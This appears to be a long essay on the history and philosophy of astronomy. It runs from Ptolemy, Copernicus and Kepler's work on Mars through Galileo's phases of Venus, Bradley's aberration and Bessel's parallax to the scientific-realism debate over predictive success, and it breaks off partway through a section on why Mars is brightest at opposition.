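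A shared yearly rate improves prediction because astronomers can estimate it from the observations of all six bodies. If each model has its own rate, they can estimate Saturn's only from observations of Saturn. If the six records are equally informative, sharing the rate reduces its uncertainty by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, and long-range forecasts drift correspondingly less.

Forster and Sober applied this reasoning to Copernicus. Sober (2000), in *Parsimony*, says that Copernicus's theory puts a common component, the relative motion of the Earth and the Sun, into the model of every planet, so a single cause accounts for many effects.

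### Objections to the argument

The calculation assumes that Ptolemy's theory has ten extra parameters, which is doubtful. Ptolemy tied the epicycles of the outer planets, and the deferents of Mercury and Venus, to the mean Sun by rule, so he never fitted a separate yearly rate to each planet. His theory therefore has no more adjustable yearly rates than Copernicus's, and Akaike's penalty is the same for both. The free scale of each planet's circles does not change this, because it has no effect on longitudes.

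Defenders of the argument can reply that Ptolemy's rules are ad hoc, since he adopted them only because the data required them, but Akaike's score does not penalize a rule for being ad hoc. The sub-family problem is an extreme case. Suppose an astronomer fits a theory with 50 adjustable parameters, then fixes them at their fitted values and calls the result a new theory with no adjustable parameters. The new theory fits exactly as well and incurs no penalty for parameters, so it always scores higher than the original.

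*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* traces the problem to the choice of theories to compare. On this view, weighing fit against simplicity is sound only for theories that people have some positive reason to consider apart from the current data. This condition rules out the theory with 50 frozen parameters. It may also favour Copernicus, because a moving Earth gives a reason to link the planets to the Sun, while Ptolemy had only the observed link. But then the support for Copernicus comes from that independent reason, and the number of parameters adds little to it.

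The penalty is also tiny beside the errors in the tables. If observational errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2′, an error of 4°7½′ is about 124 standard deviations. It lowers the log-likelihood by half the square of that number, or about 7,700. The error from one night in August 1593 therefore outweighs a saving of ten parameters many hundreds of times. Both sets of tables would score very badly, and better parameter values would matter far more than a better arrangement.

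The same arithmetic would have encouraged astronomers to add epicycles. A small extra circle whose rate is already known has two adjustable parameters, a radius and a starting angle, so its penalty is 2. If it removed an error of 8′ on a single night, it would raise the log-likelihood by ½ × (8/2)² = 8. Akaike's criterion discourages extra circles only when they do little more than fit random errors, and the large errors that Tycho found were systematic.

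Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, raises worries about the general form of the argument. Sober defends parsimony on the grounds that methods such as Akaike's behave well as the amount of data grows without limit. But astronomers have to choose between theories using a limited number of observations, and Tycho's often came from the same few weeks.

Even a perfect estimate of predictive accuracy would not show which theory is true. A false theory with a few well-measured parameters can predict better than a true one with many poorly measured ones. Two theories can also make identical predictions. If an astronomer takes Copernicus's system but holds the Earth still, with the Sun circling the Earth and the other planets circling the Sun, the predicted longitudes and the number of parameters stay the same, so both systems get the same Akaike score.

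## Kepler's accurate but false model of Mars

Johannes Kepler joined Tycho in Bohemia around 1600 and took over his work when Tycho died in 1601. Tycho's group already had a theory of Mars that, according to Boccaletti, gave the planet's longitude at opposition to within 2′ but failed for latitudes and for positions away from opposition. Kepler built a similar model, found that it fitted the oppositions very well, and then showed that it was false. His search for a replacement led him to his first two laws of planetary motion, which he published in *New Astronomy* (1609).

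### Four numbers from four oppositions

At opposition the Earth lies on the line between the Sun and Mars, so Mars has the same longitude from the Earth as from the Sun. At other times an astronomer needs a theory to work out the direction from the Sun to Mars. Kepler had twelve oppositions, ten from Tycho's records and two he observed himself in 1602 and 1604. He recalculated them for the real Sun instead of the mean Sun.

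Kepler's model was a circle with an equant. The Sun is at a distance c₁ from the centre, and the equant is at a distance c₂ on the opposite side, both as fractions of the radius. Ptolemy had made the two distances equal, but Kepler let the observations determine each one. The model also needs the direction of aphelion and a date when Mars is there. Kepler set these four adjustable parameters with the oppositions of 1587, 1591, 1593 and 1595.

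No formula gave the answer directly, so Kepler began by guessing the aphelion's direction and the date Mars reached it. The guess gives the direction of Mars from the equant at each opposition, because that direction turns at a constant rate. Each observation gives the direction of Mars from the Sun, and Mars must be where the two lines cross. If the guess is right, the four crossing points lie on one circle, and its centre lies on the line between the Sun and the equant. Kepler adjusted the aphelion until the points lay on a circle, changed the date to bring the centre closer to the line, and then had to adjust the aphelion again.

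Kepler told his readers that he had gone through this calculation at least seventy times. A computer program that Gingerich wrote needed only nine trials. Diagonal Argument recounts that Gingerich later found the reason in Kepler's manuscripts. Kepler had probably solved the whole problem five times as he improved the data.

The offsets were c₁ = 0.11332 and c₂ = 0.07232. Four parameters can be expected to match four observations, so the real test was the other eight oppositions. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of university lecture notes, extracts the errors from *New Astronomy*. The average was about 50 arcseconds and the largest was 2′12″. Kepler had also checked his earlier solutions against extra oppositions, so the test was not fully independent. He called the model his vicarious hypothesis because it stood in for the true theory.

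### Latitudes and distances

The vicarious hypothesis put the circle's centre in the wrong place, which Kepler first discovered from Mars's latitudes. The plane of Mars's orbit is tilted by 1°50′ to the plane of the Earth's, and at opposition Mars appears farther from the ecliptic when it is closer to the Earth. Near perihelion, Mars is 1.38 AU from the Sun and about 1.8° south of the ecliptic as seen from the Sun. From an Earth at 1 AU, it would appear about 6.5° south. The vicarious hypothesis puts Mars at 1.35 AU, where it would appear about 6.9° south. The difference is nearly the width of the Moon, far more than Tycho's observational errors. Kepler concluded from the latitudes that c₁ must lie between 0.080 and 0.099.

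Kepler then used longitudes away from opposition, when the Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle. Tycho's solar theory gave the direction and distance of the Sun from the Earth, and an observation gave the direction of Mars from the Earth. Kepler took the direction from the Sun to Mars from the vicarious hypothesis. He could rely on it for this because the oppositions had tested those directions all round the orbit, and the direction from the Sun to Mars doesn't depend on where the Earth is.

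The triangles gave him Mars's distance from the Sun. They placed the centre of the orbit about halfway from the Sun to the equant, while the vicarious hypothesis placed it 61% of the way. This error has little effect on Mars's predicted position at opposition, but when Mars is near perihelion and 90° from the Sun in the sky, the vicarious hypothesis would put it about 1.3° out of place. More longitudes measured at opposition would not have exposed the error, however accurate they were.

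Kepler then moved the centre to the midpoint, as in Ptolemy's model. The distances were now nearly right, but the longitudes at opposition were wrong by up to 8′. The website Kepler's Discovery quotes his remark that Ptolemy did not claim to be accurate below 10′. Tycho's observations were accurate to about 2′, so Kepler could not ignore the error. He later said this error had opened the way to a complete reform of astronomy. If Mars's orbit had been closer to a circle, or Tycho's observations less precise, the equant would have remained the standard model for some time, according to *Had the planet Mars not existed*.

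### Why the wrong centre gave better longitudes

Let *M* be the direction of Mars from the equant and *T* its direction from the Sun, both measured from perihelion. By the law of sines, the lines to Mars from the equant and from the centre differ by an angle whose sine is c₂ sin *M*. The lines from the centre and from the Sun differ by an angle whose sine is c₁ sin *T*. These angles are small, so each is nearly equal to its sine when measured in radians:

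*T* = *M* + c₂ sin *M* + c₁ sin *T*.

Now write 2*e* for the total offset c₁ + c₂. To first order, *T* is *M* + 2*e* sin *M*, and therefore sin *T* is sin *M* + *e* sin 2*M* to the accuracy needed here. Substituting this into the last term gives

*T* = *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + *e*·c₁ sin 2*M*.

For the orbit that Kepler eventually found, the last term is (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M*. The two expressions agree if c₁ = (5/4)*e*, which leaves c₂ = (3/4)*e*, so the offsets must be in the ratio 5 to 3. With equal offsets, c₁ is only *e*, and the equant's error for Mars reaches 7.5′, nearly all of Kepler's 8′.

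Kepler's fitted ratio was 0.11332/0.07232 = 1.57 instead of 5/3, or 1.67. If he had divided the same total 5 to 3, c₁ would have been 0.1160, and no longitude would have changed by more than about 0.9′, which is too little for Tycho's observations to distinguish the two ratios.

The formula also shows why longitudes barely constrain the centre's position. Moving the equant by 0.01 of the radius changes Mars's longitude as seen from the Sun by up to 34′. Moving the centre by the same amount, with the Sun and the equant fixed, changes the longitude by only about 3′ but changes the distances at perihelion and aphelion by the full 0.01. Kepler devoted a chapter to this question and also found that longitudes depend more on the equant's position than on the centre's. George Smith (2014), in *Astronomia Nova, Part 2*, calls the vicarious hypothesis a curve fit. Its extra parameter improved the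 longitudes by taking a physically wrong value that compensated for errors in the assumed path and motion.

The history of Mars counts against Rushkin's suggestion that a 5-to-3 division might have kept Ptolemy's theory in use longer. Tycho's group had already tried an unequal division. Carman and Recio (2022), in *Tycho Brahe's Appendix ad Observationes anni 1593*, describe Tycho's model as the prototype of Kepler's. Tycho's assistant Longomontanus used a small epicycle instead of an equant, but his model converts into an equant model with a ratio of 5 to 3. Kepler therefore had a division close to Rushkin's optimum, and he rejected it within a few years because he could measure distances.

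### The Sun as the cause of motion

Kepler's belief that the Sun drives the planets shaped his work before he fitted anything. An empty point cannot move a planet, so he measured from the Sun itself rather than the mean Sun, which in Copernicus's system is the centre of the Earth's orbit. This greatly simplified the latitudes. Copernicus had made the tilt of Mars's orbit oscillate, but Kepler found that it stayed constant if the orbit's plane passed through the real Sun.

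If the Sun drives all the planets, the Earth should move by the same rules as Mars. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) says that this reasoning led Kepler to study the Earth's orbit, and that *New Astronomy* almost reverses the order in which he did the work. Tycho's solar theory had uniform motion around the centre of a circle, with an offset of 0.0358. Kepler tested it with observations of Mars made 687 days apart. Mars had returned to the same place each time, but the Earth had not, so he could triangulate the Earth's positions. The offsets he found ranged from about 0.015 to 0.025. He settled on 0.018, half of Tycho's value, and gave the Earth an equant with an equal offset on the other side of the centre.

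An equant with equal offsets suited Kepler's physics. At perihelion Mars is 1 + *e* from the equant and 1 − *e* from the Sun, and at aphelion these distances are swapped. Its speed at these two points is proportional to its distance from the equant, and therefore inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. Kepler supposed that the rotating Sun pushes the planets around with a magnetic influence that weakens with distance, and he extended the rule to the whole orbit. Under this rule, the time a planet spends on a short piece of its path is proportional to its distance from the Sun.

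To find the time for a longer stretch, Kepler divided the orbit into arcs of 1° and added up their distances from the Sun. The sums were laborious, so he replaced them with the area between the Sun and the arc, a shortcut now known as his second law, or the area law. For the Earth, it agreed with Tycho's solar theory to within 34 arcseconds. The area law turned out to be right, but the rule it was meant to approximate, that speed is inversely proportional to distance from the Sun, is slightly wrong. Kepler later recognized that this rule holds only for the part of the speed at right angles to the line from the Sun.

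None of these results required the Earth to move. Kepler acknowledged that the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho could give practically the same positions. He transferred his triangles to Ptolemy's system and found that the epicycle of Mars would need its own equant. He relied on physical causes to argue that the Earth moves.

### From the circle to the ellipse

Kepler first applied the area law to Mars on a circle. He still used the vicarious hypothesis for longitudes from the Sun, and compared with it, the new model put Mars 8′21″ ahead at the first octant after aphelion and 8′1″ behind at the third. These errors are about as large as those he found with the equant and equal offsets, but they have the opposite sign. In the model, Mars moved too fast near perihelion and aphelion and too slowly in between. Under the area law, the orbit has to enclose less area at the sides to correct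 this, so it must be an oval.

Triangulated distances supported the oval. They put Mars about 800 parts inside the circle at the sides of the orbit, with an uncertainty of 100 to 200 parts, on a scale where the circle's radius is about 152,500 parts. Kepler could not tell from these distances which oval it was.

Kepler looked for a physical cause that would produce an oval orbit. He first supposed that the planet also moves uniformly around a small epicycle, which gives an egg-shaped path. To make its area easier to calculate, he approximated the egg by an ellipse narrower than the circle by 858 parts in 100,000. The octant errors reversed sign, to −8′ and +7½′. His physical reasoning had led him to flatten the orbit about twice as much as he should have.

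The remedy was to go halfway between the circle and this ellipse. In modern terms, if an orbit under the area law is narrower than a circle by a fraction *f*, the second-order term in the longitude is

((3/2)*e*² − *f*/2) sin 2*M*.

The circle gives (3/2)*e*², and the ellipse with *f* = *e*² gives *e*². The correct value, (5/4)*e*², requires *f* = *e*²/2, or about 0.0043 for Mars. Kepler obtained 0.00429 by halving 858, and then noticed by chance that 1.00429 was the secant of an angle in his diagram. This suggested a rule for the distance from the Sun at every point:

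*r* = *a*(1 + *e* cos *E*),

where *a* is the circle's radius and *E* is an angle measured at its centre from aphelion. The rule agreed with the triangulated distances.

A distance alone does not fix a path, so Kepler also had to choose the direction in which to mark it off. His first choice gave a "puffy-cheeked" orbit, which he rejected because its longitudes seemed wrong. His second gave an exact ellipse with the Sun at a focus, the orbit described by what is now called his first law. The historian D. T. Whiteside, whom Moore and colleagues quote, thought the rejection was spurious because the two paths are nearly equivalent.

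The observations therefore required an oval of about the right width, but they did not require an exact ellipse. By the formula above, a 2′ error at the octants corresponds to a change of about 0.0012 in *f*, more than a quarter of the flattening. The argument also depended on the area law, for which Kepler had little independent evidence. Isaac Newton later wrote that Kepler knew the orbit was oval and guessed that it was an ellipse.

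*Kepler's Astronomia Nova* defends the area law as a working hypothesis that let Kepler extract more from Tycho's data than he could have without it. Kepler tested the finished model on 28 observations around seven oppositions between 1583 and 1595, including nights away from opposition. The average error was less than 3′ and the largest less than 6′. The vicarious hypothesis could match this accuracy only for directions from the Sun. Kepler explained the ellipse by magnetic fibres in Mars that the Sun attracts and repels in turn, so he too had a false mechanism for a correct orbit.

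### The Rudolphine Tables and the transit of Mercury

Kepler published the Rudolphine Tables, planetary tables based on his laws, in 1627. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) describes his system as nearly 100 times more accurate than the astronomy he inherited, whose errors typically reached several degrees. For Mars, the errors fell from as much as 5° to a few arcminutes. But most of that error came from a misplaced apogee, which Tycho's group had apparently corrected before Kepler arrived. Kepler's own changes removed only about the last degree.

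A public test came in 1631, a year after Kepler's death. He had predicted that Mercury would cross the Sun's disc on November 7, and the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi watched the crossing from Paris by projecting the Sun's image onto a screen. *Pierre Gassendi and the Transit of Mercury* (Smith, 2014) reports that Kepler's predicted longitude was wrong by 13′, Lansbergen's by more than 1° and Longomontanus's by more than 4°.

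Mignard (2003), in *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631*, puts the transit nearly five hours before Kepler's predicted time. Mercury crossed the Sun at about 6′ an hour, so five hours would mean an error of about 30′, which contradicts Smith's figure. Kepler's prediction was the best of the three on either account. Smith regards the transit as the turning point for the ellipse, which few serious astronomers rejected afterwards. Gingerich (2005), in *Credentialing Kepler*, credits the transit with arousing interest in the Rudolphine Tables, which were hard to use. But the transit was weak evidence for the orbit's exact shape, because it tested Mercury at only one point of its orbit and the competing tables also differed in their parameters.

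Most of these astronomers did not adopt the area law. To find a planet's position with it, they had to solve an equation by repeated approximation. Seth Ward and others instead put an equant at the ellipse's empty focus, which made the calculation much easier. The second-order term shows what this cost them for Mars:

| Path | Rule for the motion | Coefficient of *e*² sin 2*M* | Error 45° past perihelion |
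|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Equant, equal offsets | 1 | −7.5′ |
| Circle | Equant, Kepler's unequal offsets | 1.22 | −0.9′ |
| Circle | Area law | 1.5 | +7.5′ |
| Ellipse | Equant at the empty focus | 1 | −7.5′ |
| Ellipse | Area law | 1.25 | 0 |

Changing the circle to an ellipse while keeping the equant left the old error in place, and changing only the rule for the planet's motion reversed the error's sign. Kepler's two laws improved the longitudes only when used together. Moore and colleagues note that some astronomers, such as Nicholas Mercator, defended the area law on observational grounds. The law had no accepted physical explanation until the 1680s, when Newton showed that it follows from any force directed towards the Sun.

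## The phases of Venus and the motion of the Earth

Kepler's laws greatly improved predictions of the planets' longitudes, but they did not settle whether the Earth moves. A longitude gives a planet's direction from the Earth, but not its distance or its position relative to the Sun. In 1610 telescope observations provided some of that information for Venus. Evidence that the Earth moves came later, from the study of forces and of the stars.

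### How much of Venus is lit

In Ptolemy's model, the centre of Venus's epicycle always lies in the direction of the mean Sun. The ratio of the epicycle's radius to the deferent's, 43⅙ to 60 or 0.72, determines how far Venus strays to either side of that direction. Longitudes fix only this ratio, so astronomers could not use them to tell whether Venus was nearer than the Sun, beyond it or going round it. In his *Planetary Hypotheses*, Ptolemy packed the planetary spheres tightly together, which put the whole epicycle nearer than the Sun, with its centre about halfway from the Earth to the Sun.

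The Sun lights the half of Venus that faces it. How much of that half we see depends on the angle *i* at Venus between the directions of the Sun and the Earth. The lit fraction of the disc is

½(1 + cos *i*),

so Venus looks full when *i* is 0°, half lit at 90° and dark at 180°.

By a theorem of geometry, the points where *i* is 90° form a circle whose diameter is the line from the Earth to the Sun. Venus is a crescent inside this circle and more than half lit outside it. Ptolemy's epicycle is centred on the same line, apart from the small difference between the mean and the real Sun, and its nearest and farthest points both lie between the Earth and the Sun. The whole epicycle therefore fits inside the circle, so Venus should always be a crescent. If the epicycle lay entirely beyond the Sun, Venus would always be more than half lit. Venus can show both kinds of phase only if the epicycle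 encloses the Sun.

The table follows Venus from near the far point of its epicycle to near the closest point, ignoring the small offsets of the circles:

| Angle between Venus and the Sun | Apparent width (smallest = 1) | Lit fraction with Ptolemy's distances | Lit fraction if Venus circles the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12½° | 1.0 | 25% | 98% |
| 36° | 1.4 | 35% | 79% |
| 46° (the greatest possible) | 2.5 | 29% | 50% |
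| 31° | 4.8 | 11% | 16% |

*Galileo's Double Star* describes the phases and changing size of Venus as completely inconsistent with Ptolemy's theory. But the changing size alone is consistent with it, because Venus's greatest distance from Earth is about six times its least in both arrangements. Ptolemy's model failed because it could not make Venus small and nearly full at the same time.

### Galileo's observations

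Galileo announced the discovery on December 11, 1610, in an anagram that Kepler tried and failed to solve, according to IMSS's *The phases of Venus*. Galileo sent the solution in a letter on January 1, 1611, revealing that Venus imitates the phases of the Moon. An English translation of the letter appears in the 1880 edition of Galileo's *The Sidereal Messenger*.

Galileo wrote that he had begun to watch Venus about three months earlier, when it was an evening star, perfectly round and very small. It grew as it moved away from the Sun, then began to lose its roundness and within a few days became an exact half circle. It kept that shape until it started back towards the Sun, and by the new year it was becoming a crescent. Galileo predicted that the crescent would become very thin and that, after Venus had passed the Sun and reappeared as a morning star, it would gradually fill out to a full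 disc.

He also wrote that Venus was about five times as wide as when it first appeared in the evening. Modern orbital calculations show that it was only two to three times as wide by that date. Venus reaches six times its smallest width when it passes between the Earth and the Sun, which was about two months away.

Historians disagree about whether Galileo really saw the small, round Venus that autumn. His pupil Benedetto Castelli wrote to him on December 5 that phases of Venus could confirm Copernicus's theory, and no earlier record shows that Galileo knew of them. In 1985 Richard Westfall argued that Galileo stole the idea from Castelli. Palmieri replies in *Galileo Did Not Steal the Discovery of Venus’ Phases* that Galileo could not have guessed afterwards that Venus had gone quickly from round to half lit and then hardly changed shape for about a month.

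Blåsjö takes the opposite view in *Galileo could have simulated his early data on the phases of Venus*, and *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) describes a test of it. Blåsjö blacked out half of a white spherical lamp, set it 4.34 metres from a point representing the Sun, and photographed it from positions on a circle of radius 6 metres. The photographs reproduced the uneven changes. Galileo could therefore have reconstructed the earlier phases, though this does not show that he did.

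The case against Ptolemy is the same whichever account is right, because in both Galileo was observing Venus on December 18, when it was exactly half lit. If Venus's epicycle lay wholly below the Sun, as Ptolemy placed it, the planet could never be half lit so far from the Sun in the sky.

### What the phases refuted

Galileo concluded that Venus is a dark body lit by the Sun and that it circles the Sun. The range of phases alone supports only the weaker conclusion that the Sun lies somewhere inside Venus's epicycle. Venus would appear as a crescent and as more than half lit at different times for any deferent radius between 0.58 and 3.6 times the Sun's distance.

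The timing of the half phase narrows down where the epicycle's centre lies. When Venus is at its greatest angle from the Sun, the line of sight from Earth is tangent to the epicycle, so it is perpendicular to the radius that ends at Venus. Venus looks half lit only when sunlight reaches it at 90° to the line of sight. To do so at this point, the light must arrive along that radius, which means that the Sun must be at the epicycle's centre. If the centre were only 80% of the way to the Sun, Venus would be 40% lit at its greatest angle. Galileo saw it half lit, so the Sun had to be at or near the centre.

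The observations refuted the distances Ptolemy gave for Venus, but not his ratio of 0.72 or the longitudes he calculated from it. An astronomer could enlarge both circles until the epicycle's centre coincided with the Sun and still keep the Earth at rest. Tycho had already proposed such a system, in which all the planets circle the Sun.

### Tycho's system

In Tycho's system the five planets circle the Sun, while the Sun and the Moon circle a motionless Earth. It differs from Copernicus's system only by the step that brought the Earth to rest in the model of Mars. At each moment that step shifts all the bodies by the same amount in the same direction, so every distance and angle between the bodies is the same in both systems. The two systems therefore predict the same apparent widths and phases, as well as the same longitudes. *Galileo, Ignoramus* recounts that Kepler compared them to two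 ways of drawing a circle with a compass: turning the pen arm, or holding the compass still and turning the paper.

If the Earth travels round a large orbit, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over a year, an effect called stellar parallax. Tycho found no such shift. He calculated that the stars would have to be at least 700 times as far away as Saturn for it to be too small for him to detect, and he thought so much empty space absurd.

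Early telescopes seemed to support Tycho. Graney (2009), in *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong*, argues that a skilled observer of the time had good reason to prefer a Tychonic system, as the German astronomer Simon Marius did. Small telescopes spread a star's light into a little disc. Anyone who took the disc for the star's real width would have thought the star much closer than it is, so its lack of parallax would have counted against a moving Earth.

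Astronomers began to move away from Ptolemy before they observed the phases of Venus. Around 1600 Kepler wrote that practically no one doubted that the planets circle the Sun, and that only the Sun's own motion was in dispute. That dispute lasted for most of the seventeenth century. *Teaching Galileo?* (2011) describes the frontispiece of a book by the Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli, in which Ptolemy's system lies discarded on the ground while a system like Tycho's outweighs Copernicus's on a balance. In the 1670s the English scientist Robert Hooke wrote that the argument might go on indefinitely unless someone detected parallax, according to *The Naked Eye Stars as Data Supporting Galileo's Copernican Views* (2008).

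### Newton's argument from forces

Tycho's and Copernicus's systems give the bodies the same relative positions but imply different forces. Kepler had argued that small bodies go round large ones, as Jupiter's moons go round Jupiter, so the Earth should go round the Sun. Newton turned this into a calculation in a passage he added to a short tract he had written in 1684, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* quotes. The forces that bodies exert on each other cannot change the motion of their common centre of gravity, so Newton took that point, rather than the Earth or the Sun, as the centre of the planetary system.

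To locate it, he had to compare how strongly the Sun and the planets attract other bodies. If a moon or planet orbits at a distance *a* in a time *T*, the central body's strength is proportional to

*a*³/*T*².

In modern figures, Jupiter's largest moon orbits at 0.00716 AU in 7.15 days, and the Earth orbits the Sun at 1 AU in 365¼ days. The Sun's gravitational pull is therefore about 1,050 times Jupiter's at the same distance. The same calculation using the Moon's orbit makes the Sun's pull about 330,000 times the Earth's. The centre of mass of the Sun and the Earth is therefore only about 450 kilometres from the Sun's centre, so the Earth does nearly all the moving.

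Jupiter's pull is much stronger than the Earth's and puts the common centre of Jupiter and the Sun just outside the Sun's surface. Newton's argument therefore corrected Copernicus as well as Tycho. Schliesser notes in *Newton's Principia* that Newton showed that the Sun itself moves, though never far from the centre of gravity.

*The History of Astrometry* (2012) credits Newton with removing any final doubt that the Earth moves, but anyone who rejected his theory of gravity could also reject the argument for the Earth's motion that relied on it. Many scientists disputed the theory for much of the eighteenth century, mainly because Newton gave no mechanism for the force. Until about 1750, the theory also accounted for only half of the motion of the Moon's apogee.

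### Bradley and the aberration of starlight

The first direct evidence of the Earth's motion came from an unsuccessful search for parallax. In December 1725 the English astronomer James Bradley and his friend Samuel Molyneux began measuring the position of the star Gamma Draconis, which passes almost overhead in London. Parallax would have put the star farthest south in December and farthest north in June. Instead, it was farthest south in March and farthest north in September, and it shifted by 39 arcseconds (″) in total, or about two-thirds of an arcminute.

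Bradley, in *A Letter from the Reverend Mr. James Bradley*, published in 1729, explained the shift by the speed of light. While starlight travels down a telescope's tube, the Earth carries the tube forward, so the observer has to tilt it slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion. Someone who walks through vertical rain tilts an umbrella forward for the same reason. If the Earth moves at speed *v* across the starlight and light moves at speed *c*, the angle α of the tilt is given by

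tan α = *v*/*c*.

This effect, called aberration, depends on the direction of the Earth's motion, whereas parallax depends on the Earth's position in its orbit. The direction of motion is at right angles to the line from the Sun to the Earth, which explains the three-month delay.

Bradley then tested the explanation on other stars. Parallax would be smaller for more distant stars, but aberration should have the same maximum for all of them. He used eight stars, bright and faint, to calculate the circle that a star at right angles to the Earth's orbit would trace, and each gave a diameter of 40″ to 41″. This makes α about 20″ and *c* about 10,000 times *v*, so light would take 8 minutes 13 seconds to reach the Earth from the Sun. The modern value is 8 minutes 19 seconds. Earlier astronomers had obtained times of 7 and 11 minutes from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Those measurements did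 not depend on observations of stars, so the rough agreement was good evidence for Bradley's explanation.

Bradley still found no parallax and concluded that for Gamma Draconis it was probably less than 1″. He admitted that opponents of Copernicus could use this against him, and could also deny both the Earth's motion and the finite speed of light. But they would then have had to explain why every star moves with the same yearly period and the same 20″ limit.

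### Bessel and stellar parallax

In 1838 the German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel announced the parallax that Tycho and Bradley had failed to find. He chose 61 Cygni, a faint double star, because it moves unusually fast across the sky and was therefore probably close. Over a year he measured its angular distance from each of two fainter stars near it in the sky about a hundred times. Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, give his result as 0.314″ ± 0.020″. The Gaia spacecraft has since measured 0.286″, and Reid and Menten attribute most of Bessel's error to the effect of temperature on his instrument.

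A parallax of 0.286″ means the distance from the Earth to the Sun would span that angle as seen from 61 Cygni. The star is therefore about 75,000 times as far away as Saturn, and Tycho had found 700 times absurd. Tycho could not have detected the shift, because his typical error was about 400 times as large.

The German astronomer Wilhelm Struve had published a tentative parallax for the star Vega a year earlier. His figure of 0.125″ was very close to the true 0.130″, but only by luck. When Reid and Menten analysed his two sets of measurements separately, one gave 0.252″ and the other an impossible −0.225″. After making more observations, Struve dropped the second set and arrived at 0.261″, twice the true value. Bessel's result was less accurate than Struve's first figure but much better supported.

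Astronomers needed far more accurate instruments than Tycho's to detect aberration and parallax, and they had to point them at the stars, because more accurate planetary longitudes could never have distinguished Tycho's system from Copernicus's. A defender of a motionless Earth could still have reproduced the parallaxes by making every star travel round a yearly circle the size of the Sun's orbit. But nothing in Newton's dynamics would keep the stars on such circles, while the Sun's gravity is enough to keep the Earth in its orbit.

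## What Ptolemy's successful predictions prove

By the nineteenth century, astronomers had direct evidence that the Earth moves and that Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets was therefore false. Yet with the right parameters, his model of Mars could have predicted the planet's position in the sky to within 1°. Philosophers of science disagree about whether predictive success is a reason to believe what a theory says about things nobody can observe. Ancient astronomers could see only the planets' directions, so they could not observe the planets' paths through space.

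### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists hold that a successful theory's account of unobservable things is at least approximately true. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If nothing like electrons existed, calculations about electrons could keep agreeing with experiments only by an astonishing coincidence.

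A false theory can make correct predictions, because true conclusions can follow from false premises. The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius used this point against Copernicus in 1581. According to *The case of early Copernicanism* (Crupi, 2023), Clavius thought it unsurprising that someone as ingenious as Copernicus had found another way to derive motions that astronomers already knew.

Realists reply that a false theory could predict correctly by coincidence, but that this is very improbable. In *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, Alai (2021) reasons that the less probable a result is, the fewer theories entail it, so scientists are unlikely to hit by chance on a false theory that does. He gives the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with electrons, which predicted the strength of the electron's magnetism to within about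 4 parts in 100 million. The philosopher John Wright put the chance of a false theory doing so well at about 5 in 100 million. But that estimate treats a false theory's predictions as random guesses, whereas Ptolemy had adjusted his circles until they agreed with observations.

Realists therefore rely on novel predictions, which are correct predictions of facts that scientists did not use to build the theory. Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, distinguishes temporal novelty, where nobody yet knows the predicted fact, from use-novelty, where scientists may know it but did not use it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, say novelty matters partly because a successful prediction is evidence against overfitting.

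### Laudan's list and the selective reply

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) challenged the link between a theory's success and its truth by listing successful theories whose central objects do not exist. The list begins with the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy and includes phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly release; caloric, a weightless fluid of heat; and the ether, a medium that supposedly carries light. Laudan guessed that there were six such theories for every successful one whose objects scientists still accept.

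According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, it is unclear where this ratio comes from or how to count theories. But the argument works without an exact ratio, because a few clear cases of false theories with novel successes would show that such success does not require truth.

Some realists limited their claim to "mature" sciences. Laudan objected that they generally call a science mature when its new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, so their claim that mature theories survive is true by definition.

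In the 1990s the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos gave a better reply, now called selective realism. They argued that only the parts of a theory that produce its novel predictions need to be approximately true, and that later theories should keep those parts. For example, the physicist Augustin Fresnel used the ether to derive equations for how much light a surface reflects. Physicists have abandoned the ether, but the same equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism.

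Selective realists need a way to identify which parts of a theory were needed for its successful predictions. Psillos proposed that a hypothesis is essential to a prediction if no other available hypothesis could take its place. Lyons found this too vague to apply, since Psillos did not specify when the alternative has to be available. Alai proposes a simpler test, in which a successful prediction justifies belief in a hypothesis only if no weaker part of the hypothesis would have been enough to make that prediction. Suppose Newton had written that a demigod inside each body pulls on the demigods in all other bodies, with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The force law alone would give the same predictions, so their success would not be evidence for demigods.

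### Why Mars should be brightest at opposition

Although the ancient spheres come first on Laudan's list, philosophers rarely used geocentric astronomy to test selective realism. Carman and Díez (2015) argue in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* that it is a strong test, because Ptolemy made several successful novel predictions from hypotheses that later astronomers seem to have dropped. Díez and colleagues explain one of these predictions, about the brightness of Mars.

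In an epicycle model, Mars could move around its epicycle in the same direction as the epicycle moves around the deferent, or in the opposite direction. Mars appears slowest, and moves backwards, on the side of the epicycle nearest the Earth if the directions are the same, but appears slowest on the far side if they are opposite.

The changes in its speed show which is right. Mars appears to move at its average speed when the line of sight from the Earth just touches the epicycle, because its motion on the epicycle is then directly towards or away from the observer. With Ptolemy's sizes, and ignoring the small offsets, this happens 49° from the epicycle's nearest point and 131° from its farthest. Mars takes 780 days to go from one nearest point to the next, which gives these intervals:

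| Direction on the epicycle | From fastest to average speed | From average to slowest speed | Distance when slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the deferent | 284 days | 106 days | 20.5 units |
| Opposite to the deferent | 106 days | 284 days | 99.5 units |

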